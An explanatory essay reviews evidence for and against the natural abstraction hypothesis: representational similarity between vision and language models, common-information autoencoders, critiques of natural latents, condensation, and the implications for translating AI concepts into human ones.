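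Koepke and colleagues also studied photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories, using captions of up to 500 words. They ranked all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. The correlation between a vision model and a language model peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each representation, and fell to 0.55 when they included all directions. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

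The shared part therefore looks small, as with the two thermometers in the bath, whose rounded readings nearly always matched. The thermometers' finer digits differed because of noise, but noise doesn't explain the differences here. The order of items within a category was very similar across six language models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Each kind of network has consistent fine structure, but the two kinds arrange the same items differently.

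The trend reported in 2024 has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the original study did not become more similar to DINOv2 at the predicted rate, and their similarity scores seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when vision models improve at the same time.

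### Matching features and translating between models

Two networks could contain the same features but give them different strengths. Bangachev and colleagues looked for such features in 24 models, which produced 30 representations of a set of captioned photographs. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each representation. Nearest-neighbour scores were usually higher for these features than for the original representations, especially between text and images. They also paired features from different models to get the best overall match, which was thousands of standard deviations better than after shuffling the items. Coincidence can't explain this, but in a large data set even a modest match can be that far above chance.

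They propose that a network's representation of an item X has the form

f(X) = A · (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise.

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the item has, and it is the same for every network. Each network has its own strengths M and directions A for the attributes, and ⊙ multiplies M and Z(X) entry by entry. Items that share many attributes are close together in any good network, but their exact distances depend on M and A. This would explain why items have similar neighbours across networks even though the geometry differs.

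If this model is right, Z(X) is a natural candidate for a compact shared latent. For a caption, Bangachev and colleagues allowed 32 active features, which take about 330 bits to identify. For a photograph processed by an image-only model, they allowed 128, which take about 1,100 bits. But they chose these limits themselves, so the figures don't measure how much the networks share.

Text models also agreed more about common words than rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as one would expect if each network estimated the same thing from a limited sample. However, training collections also overlap most for common words.

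Translating between models is a more demanding test. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces *vec2vec*, a method that learns to convert one text model's representations into another's without seeing any text represented by both. In two tests, the translated representation was closest to that of the correct text 99 and 95 percent of the time. Without translation, the correct text had an average rank of about 4,100, roughly what guessing would give among 8,000 texts. Picking one text out of 8,000 takes 13 bits, so the two models' representations must share at least that much information. This is strong evidence that text models organize text in similar ways.

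### Estimating shared information directly

We can also train a network to extract what two views have in common. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) does this for pairs of images. Each image has its own encoder, which produces a common part and a private part, and a decoder has to reconstruct the image from both. Training penalizes differences between the two common parts. It also penalizes private information more heavily than common information, so anything both encoders can find ends up in the common part.

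The main test used pairs of computer-generated pictures of objects. The two pictures in each pair had the same scale, shape and viewing angle, while the colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently.

| Factor | Shared by the pair? | Bits in the factor | Bits in the common part | Bits in the private part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Yes | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | Yes | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
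| Angle | Yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Each colour | No | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |

The common part held about 8.5 of the 8.9 shared bits. The model's own estimate of that part's size was 15 bits, so this estimate could be far too high on unfamiliar data. The method gave similar results for still images of simple flat shapes, where only the shape's position was private. For pairs of handwritten digits, it separated the shared digit from its unshared rotation. In short artificial videos, frames generally shared less information the further apart they were.

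Kleinman and colleagues sampled the shared and private factors of the computer-generated pictures independently, so an exact natural latent existed by design. They showed that a network can find such a latent without being told what it is, but real photographs may not contain one.

The learnable Gray-Wyner network of de Andrade and colleagues deals with cases where the information shared by two tasks cannot all be separated cleanly. It compresses data for the tasks into one common channel and two private ones. The designer can minimize either the total number of bits in the three channels or the total number the two receivers get, which counts common bits twice. If all the shared information can be separated cleanly, both goals lead to the same common channel.

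On artificial data with 1.32 bits of mutual information, the common channel carried more than the estimated mutual information when training minimized the total, and less when it minimized the amount the receivers got. Wyner's common information and Gács and Körner's differ in the same way. The channels also used considerably more bits than theory requires.

They then trained the network to identify handwritten digits and their colours. When each digit always had the same colour, most of the information went into the common channel. When colours were random, that channel was almost empty. When each digit had its own range of possible colours, the tasks shared 1.4 bits that were hard to separate, and compression was less efficient.

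De Andrade and colleagues also tried two pairs of tasks on real photographs: labelling the parts of street scenes and estimating depth, and detecting objects and locating key points such as joints. The common channel saved many bits, but it seemed to carry less than the estimated mutual information when they minimized how much the receivers got. They conclude that complete separation is often impossible. Their network learned both tasks together from the same image, so we can't infer from these results what separately trained networks would find.

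### Similar geometry and shared latents

A high similarity score between two networks is no evidence that the latent they share is small, because two networks that passed on every pixel unchanged would also score perfectly. The best evidence that it is small comes from comparisons between images and text. At about one bit per character, a 100-character caption contains about 100 bits, so a language model that reads only the caption can't share more than that with a vision model. But the person who wrote the caption set this limit, so it doesn't show that the scene has a compact summary.

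A summary variable is redundant if each view of the data reveals it on its own. When two networks receive the same input, redundancy is trivial, because each could compute anything the other can. The nearly perfect translations of vec2vec are therefore weak evidence of redundancy. Photographs and captions are different views, so comparing networks trained on them is a real test, and there the agreement is clear only at a coarse level.

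None of these similarity scores shows whether the shared features explain all the dependence between the views. Testing that would require checking whether photographs and captions become independent once we know the shared features. Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks gives some reason for optimism, since a network that does well on many tasks must keep most of the information those tasks require. But some of that information may be in features that the networks don't share.

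These scores can also understate how similar two networks are. Suppose both networks record an object's colour and shape, but one uses large numbers for colour and small ones for shape, and the other does the opposite. An object's nearest neighbours will differ between the two networks, although rescaling would convert one representation into the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies only that we can compute the natural latent from each network, not that distances match.

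*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share semantic structure but sees no good reason to say they are approaching an underlying reality. Huh and colleagues describe that reality as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution isn't itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that networks may converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

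*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis as the claim that all observations arise from a single latent space. In this general form, the hypothesis is hard to disprove, because the complete state of the world would count as such a latent. It becomes a claim about compact summaries only if it also requires that the latent be much smaller than the data and that networks can recover it.

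### Shared training or a shared world?

Networks might also agree because people train them on similar data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this by training pairs of small image and text models whose training sets overlapped by a chosen amount. CKA generally rose with the overlap. In another experiment, both networks were trained on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but with different labels. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the networks became.

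These experiments show that shared data and shared tasks both contribute to the agreement between networks, but not that they explain all of it. Even when the two networks in a pair had no training examples in common, their training sets came from the same collection. Two networks that estimated the same real structure would also become more alike if they shared examples, because they would share sampling errors. Li and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture.

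Shared data could be enough to explain why DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA have the same broad categories, even though they had no training examples in common. DINOv2 learned from images alone and OpenLLaMA from text alone, which is the best argument against the shared-data explanation. But people chose both the images and the text, and they photograph and write about many of the same things, such as dogs, cars and food. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect agreement on broad categories from overlapping internet data.

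Architecture may matter too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 after training, compared with 0.864 for models with random weights. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. This is a good reason to distrust raw similarity between language models. But random layers can preserve some of the similarities in their input, so untrained models may have similar representations simply because they receive the same text. Shared input can't explain why a photograph and its caption have similar neighbours.

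Researchers could distinguish these explanations using simulated worlds with known latents. A program could generate scenes and produce a picture and a sound recording of each. One network would learn from the pictures and another from the sounds. In one world, a few factors would explain everything the pictures and sounds have in common. In another, the pictures and sounds would be just as strongly related, but through many weak links that no small set of factors could replace.

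| If agreement comes mainly from | we should expect |
|---|---|
| Shared architecture | less agreement between different architectures |
| Shared examples | less agreement when the networks learn from different scenes |
| People's choice of scenes | less agreement when the two sets of scenes are chosen differently |
| Compact latents in the world | agreement despite all three changes, but much less in the second world |

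The experimenters should test the two natural latent conditions by measuring, in bits, how well each trained network alone predicts the known factors and how much dependence between the views those factors leave unexplained. Much of what they need already exists, since Kleinman and colleagues' pictures have known shared factors and Li and colleagues' method controls the overlap in training data.

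A simulation could show that networks find compact latents when such latents exist, but not how often they exist outside the laboratory. To estimate that, one could make the same measurements on recordings that nobody selected, such as those from a camera and a microphone left running in a forest.

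## What these results mean for the natural abstraction hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions* breaks the natural abstraction hypothesis into nine subclaims. Four of them bear directly on how common compact summaries are, and those four don't all require the same kind of summary.

| Subclaim | Must the summaries be exact? | Must they be small? | Must minds share them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe abstracts well | No | Yes, compared with the system | No |
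| Minds learn subsets of the same abstractions | No | Only in total, compared with the world | Yes |
| These abstractions are roughly discrete | No, but slight variants must be rare | No | Yes |
| Most information is not redundant | No | Yes, compared with the system | No |

None of the four needs an exact summary, so the PKD theorem doesn't threaten any of them directly.

Chan, Lang and Jenner regard some version of the first subclaim as uncontroversial. Their example is a computer running a program. We could describe it by the motion of every electron, but the voltages at certain points on the chips predict its behaviour almost as well, and a diagram of idealized logic gates is usually good enough. Each step discards nearly all the detail, and each can fail, as when an overheating chip gives an answer inconsistent with its logic. "Small" is relative here, so even a genome of 6 billion bits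 counts.

The second subclaim is that many kinds of mind draw on the same limited stock of information. One mind may track a gear's speed and another its mass, but neither tracks the jitter of a particular atom. Two minds could still have no concepts in common, because the parts of the stock they use might not overlap. The hypothesis fills this gap with a further subclaim, that general-purpose minds can learn any natural abstraction they come across unless it is too complex for them.

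Approximation causes the most trouble for discreteness. An exact natural latent is unique apart from its encoding, but approximate summaries can come in continuous families. When Alice and Bob rounded their precise thermometer readings to the nearest tenth of a degree, they could have put the boundaries between steps anywhere. Every choice gives a value that both can nearly always determine, and nothing in the data favours one choice over another, so these concepts form a continuum. If another pair of observers puts the boundaries halfway between theirs, each pair's rounded value leaves only one bit of uncertainty about the other's, out of the 7 bits it contains.

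The gear example has a similar problem. The gear's speed and temperature both recur throughout the metal, so the natural latent contains both. Any reversible recoding of the pair counts as the same latent, and Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that no theorem singles out speed and temperature as the right way to divide it.

The last subclaim is about proportions. The area law supports it for matter in equilibrium, and glass is also consistent with it, even though glass stores a lot of information.

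### Approximate latents over different parts of the world

According to Wentworth, theorems can show which summaries different minds would share, but finding out how many such summaries the world contains requires observation. Wentworth and Lorell write that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

Part of the evidence that minds share concepts comes from language. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples. Each answer to "Is this a dog?" gives at most one bit of information, so ten answers can't single out one concept from more than about a thousand equally plausible ones. The baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but people also share a biology, and Chan, Lang and Jenner consider similarities between human minds only weak evidence about minds in general. Neural networks are a less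 human comparison, but the agreement between those trained on images and those trained on text is clear only at a coarse level.

The main theorem implies that any latent that mediates must encode the natural one, but a mind could still encode a lot of extra information. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect minds to use the natural latent itself. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a limited-capacity channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track what can be learned from every one of them. When a natural latent exists, it is both the smallest mediator and the information that every input reveals.

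They also describe a common way for approximate latents to arise. Suppose that over some period one part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same, while everything else gets mixed so thoroughly that its starting state no longer helps predict it. The stable part is then nearly a natural latent between the system's first and last states. Over a year, for example, a window's width almost certainly stays the same, while the positions of the air molecules beside it get thoroughly mixed.

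Different latents are natural over different parts of the world. The features cats share appear in cats all over the Earth, whereas one cat's genome appears only in that cat's cells. Wentworth and Lorell expect latents that cover more of the world to matter to more minds, unless a mind has a particular reason to care about a narrower one. A reader doubted that breadth was the right guide, because a mouse needs to avoid the cat every time, and most of what cats have in common may be irrelevant to that.

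### What the theorems leave unproved

Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they object to treating the theorems as significant evidence for this. When they wrote in 2023, no theorem showed that selection or training makes minds converge, that natural abstractions are discrete, or that redundant information is low-dimensional (the gap in the telephone theorem). These gaps remain, since Wentworth and Lorell's two informal reasons are not proofs. One reader added that a hypothesis about what minds learn needs learning theory, the study of how much data and computation learning takes.

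Another gap is that information theory doesn't account for how hard a translation is to compute. *Natural Abstractions* gives the extreme case of a one-way permutation, a reversible function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. Its input and output contain the same information. If one mind stored the input and another the output, their latents would be equivalent under the theorem, even though the second mind could not in practice work out the first one's latent. Wentworth agreed and was already working on the problem.

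Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a harsher review in March 2023, although he shared the underlying hope. He imagined trying to predict the velocity of particle 57 in a box of ideal gas a long time from now. Someone who knew the starting state precisely enough could simulate every collision. Anyone without that knowledge, even a superintelligence, can do no better than the standard distribution of velocities for a gas with that much energy. No cleverer choice of quantity would improve the forecast even slightly. The hope is that the concepts of trees and windows are like energy in this respect.

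One of Soares's complaints was about a theorem that applies Wentworth's redrawing process to infinitely many variables. Let F be everything that this process conserves. If we know F and skip the first k variables in any sequence of distinct variables, the information that the rest give about any finite-entropy feature of the system approaches zero as k grows. With finitely many variables, the sequence runs out. Soares also found an infinite example in which the limit differed from what the finite approximations suggested, and objected that the world has only finitely many windows. Natural latents, which the current theory uses, need only two variables, so this complaint applies only to the older theory.

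Soares's other complaint was about generalized PKD. The theorem involves two things that might be small, the parameter θ and the summary G of what the data reveal about θ. Wentworth had interpreted the theorem as showing that a small θ was enough. Soares replied that the theorem assumes a small G, which is close to assuming the conclusion, and that the interesting question is when and why such summaries exist. Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap" and that he had repeatedly confused θ and G.

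An exact summary G can be much larger than θ. For the Cauchy distribution, θ is one number, but G is the whole sorted sample. With many independent draws from a well-behaved smooth model, an approximate summary can be almost as small as θ, so Wentworth's step from a small θ to a small G was roughly right in that setting. Neither theory explains why θ, the information that distant parts of the world have in common, should be small in the first place.

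Wentworth defended the informal style of this work by arguing that one shouldn't add formal detail before finding the right formalism. He also said he had a lot of evidence, which outsiders couldn't necessarily check, for a rough version of the hypothesis. That may be a sensible way to do research, but it gives other people little reason to become more confident in the hypothesis.

Soares expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow a great many natural abstractions. Which ones a mind uses would then depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals.

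### Concepts that depend on goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post from November 2024, goes further and argues that when minds converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the minds are similar.

Its main example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each of which starts black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. If this player's program has to be short, it will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". With plenty of memory, it could instead store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. Another player scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the 4-by-4 centre, and so uses the concepts "rim" and "centre". Both players see the grid in the same way, so the difference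 in their concepts comes from their goals.

The post concludes that we should expect minds to converge on the same concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. This is very close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

The game doesn't refute the theory of natural latents. The pixels start out independent, so different parts of the grid share no information for a natural latent to capture. But the players still need concepts, which shows that natural latents can't be the only source of them. After the game, the player's identity is an exact natural latent between the top and bottom halves of the board for an observer who sees the final board but doesn't know who played. A single pixel from the top row reveals it, and so does one from the lower half of the centre. A reader made the related point that if both players used the same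 board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

Wentworth replied that minds need mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions, but not the same senses or goals, as long as general-purpose ability is useful for their goals and they have that ability. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. A mind can avoid natural abstractions by reasoning at a lower level, which takes an enormous amount of computation, or by being wrong. Wentworth expects reasoning that is both efficient and correct to use them, and said that showing that minds with different goals don't converge would be a classic way to falsify the hypothesis.

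This makes the hypothesis testable, although the condition about general ability could be used to dismiss counterexamples. Measuring how much a mind's concepts change as its goals change would make that harder. Alex Altair, whose conversation with the post's author helped inspire it, suggested that small changes in goals might barely affect concepts, and that only exponentially larger ones would change them a lot. The post mentions no attempt to measure this.

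### Two particles and the choice of variables

Natural latents also depend on how we divide the world into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with two particles that are always on the same side of an origin. For a numerical version, suppose the pair is centred 5 metres to the right or left, with equal probability. Each particle's offset from that centre is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Their positions, X₁ and X₂, then almost always have the same sign. We can tell from either position which side the pair is on, and once we know the side, the positions are independent. The side is therefore a nearly perfect natural latent of one bit.

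We can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and their separation. If they have equal masses, these are

C = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and D = X₁ − X₂.

The side shifts both positions equally, so it cancels out of D. The random errors enter C as a sum and D as a difference, and the sum and difference of two independent normal errors with the same variance are independent. C and D therefore share no information. Only C still reveals the side, so the side is no longer a natural latent, even though C and D together keep all the information about the particles. Similarly, the readings of the original thermometers in the bath share 1.2 bits, but their average and difference share none.

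The best available answer is that physics favours some divisions over others. Wentworth argues that because influences travel locally, the natural parts are patches of space and time. How we encode each patch doesn't matter, because reversibly recoding one variable leaves mutual information unchanged. Descriptions that mix distant patches, as C and D do, cause the problem, but an agent doesn't normally sense the world that way. A reader who studies how to divide a quantum state into branches faces a similar choice of variables and also uses locality to settle it.

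This answer works particularly well for two observers in different places. If one stands next to each particle, their data are X₁ and X₂, and neither can calculate C alone. The answer is less complete as a general rule. A co-author of the critique replied to Wentworth that physicists quite reasonably describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Many small local changes of variable can also add up to a global one if they overlap. Locality also doesn't determine how big the patches should be, which matters for a die because its bias is redundant across large batches of rolls but not across single rolls. And some data, such as a table of medical records, have no obvious geometry.

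### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, which Abram Demski explains in a 2025 review, *Condensation*, starts from efficient description instead. Ordinary compression makes a whole body of data as short as possible, but one usually has to unpack all of it to learn anything. The follow-up post *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) describes condensation as sorting the information into separate droplets, so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

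Demski imagines an information desk where clerks answer questions using notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, giving those equations their own notebook helps, because the clerk then fetches them only once for a visitor who asks about both subjects. In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables, the notebooks are latents, and entropy measures the length of the text.

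The clerk can never fetch less text than the entropy of the answers. A *perfect* condensation reaches this minimum for every set of questions. Suppose the two questions are "What is Alice's bit?" and "What is Bob's bit?", where the bits differ 10 percent of the time. The minimum is 1 bit for either question and 1.47 bits for both. Three ways of organizing the notebooks need the following extra bits:

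| Contents of the shared notebook | Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Alice's bit | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

No arrangement can reduce all three figures to zero. With a shared notebook Λ and an efficient private notebook for each answer, the extra text is H(Λ|X₁) for the first question and H(Λ|X₂) for the second. For both questions together it is

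I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂).

The first two quantities are the redundancy errors of a deterministic natural latent. The third is its mediation error plus a term no larger than either redundancy error. For two views, a perfect condensation therefore requires an exact natural latent, and is just as rare. A good approximate natural latent gives a good approximate condensation.

Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond. This *comparison theorem* doesn't need exact latents, but Demski notes that a nearly perfect condensation is not always possible.

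Condensation adds a system of latents, each tied to its own group of questions. In a machine with two meshed gears inside a metal casing, all three parts have about the same temperature, but only the gears have linked speeds. A condensation would put the temperature in a notebook for all three and the speed in a notebook for the gears. The comparison theorem matches each latent together with any that have more tags, so it identifies temperature by itself but speed only in combination with temperature. Another mind could still use a mixture of the two in place of speed. In a stricter version of the theory, every notebook has to be readable by itself, which would rule out the mixture if speed and temperature are independent. This partly provides the discreteness that a single natural latent can't.

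According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective. Eisenstat wants an intersubjective theory, in which minds can share concepts without any set of concepts being universally correct. Demski observes that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this aim, because it gives conditions under which a correct set of latents exists. But the set is correct only for a given list of questions, and the two players of the pixel game would ask different questions. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed.

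### Translating between human and AI concepts

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and Lorell explain how natural latents could help to connect an AI system's concepts to human ones. Suppose a person models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while a neural network predicts the same numbers using internal activity that nobody understands. We treat the first 100 numbers and the next 100 as two views. A researcher can then test any group of the network's activations in two ways:

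- If the activations explain all the dependence between the two batches, they must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other information.
- If either batch is enough to work out the activations, the bias must encode them.

Activations that pass both tests are equivalent to the bias. The network may have learned from data the person has never seen, as long as both make the same predictions about these numbers.

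Because exact natural latents are rare, these tests can guarantee only an approximate translation, with an error of about half a bit for each unknown parameter of the die. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the errors. A translation with a small average error can still fail badly in rare situations, as it did for the million-bit channel, and those situations may matter most for safety.

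Most of the method still works. The theorem's bound on the translation error shrinks in proportion to the errors of the latents, so good approximate latents give good translations. The method doesn't need summaries of fixed dimension, so it doesn't matter that PKD makes them rare. People also communicate well enough with concepts that match only roughly.

Other obstacles would remain even if exact latents existed everywhere. Two latents can contain the same information with no practical way to convert one into the other. Wentworth and Lorell also expect everyday concepts such as cars or rolling to be more complicated structures built from several natural latents, rather than single ones. They had started with a simple model of clusters in which two sets of latents are each natural given the other. Translating the word "car" would require guarantees for structures of that kind.

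If good approximate latents were rare too, alignment researchers would have to change their plans. In the best case that Chan, Lang and Jenner describe, human values are natural abstractions, and even crude ways of pointing an AI system at them might work. If only simpler human concepts are natural, researchers could still expect to find recognizable versions of them inside AI systems. If even those aren't natural, it may make more sense to work on getting AI systems to use human concepts.
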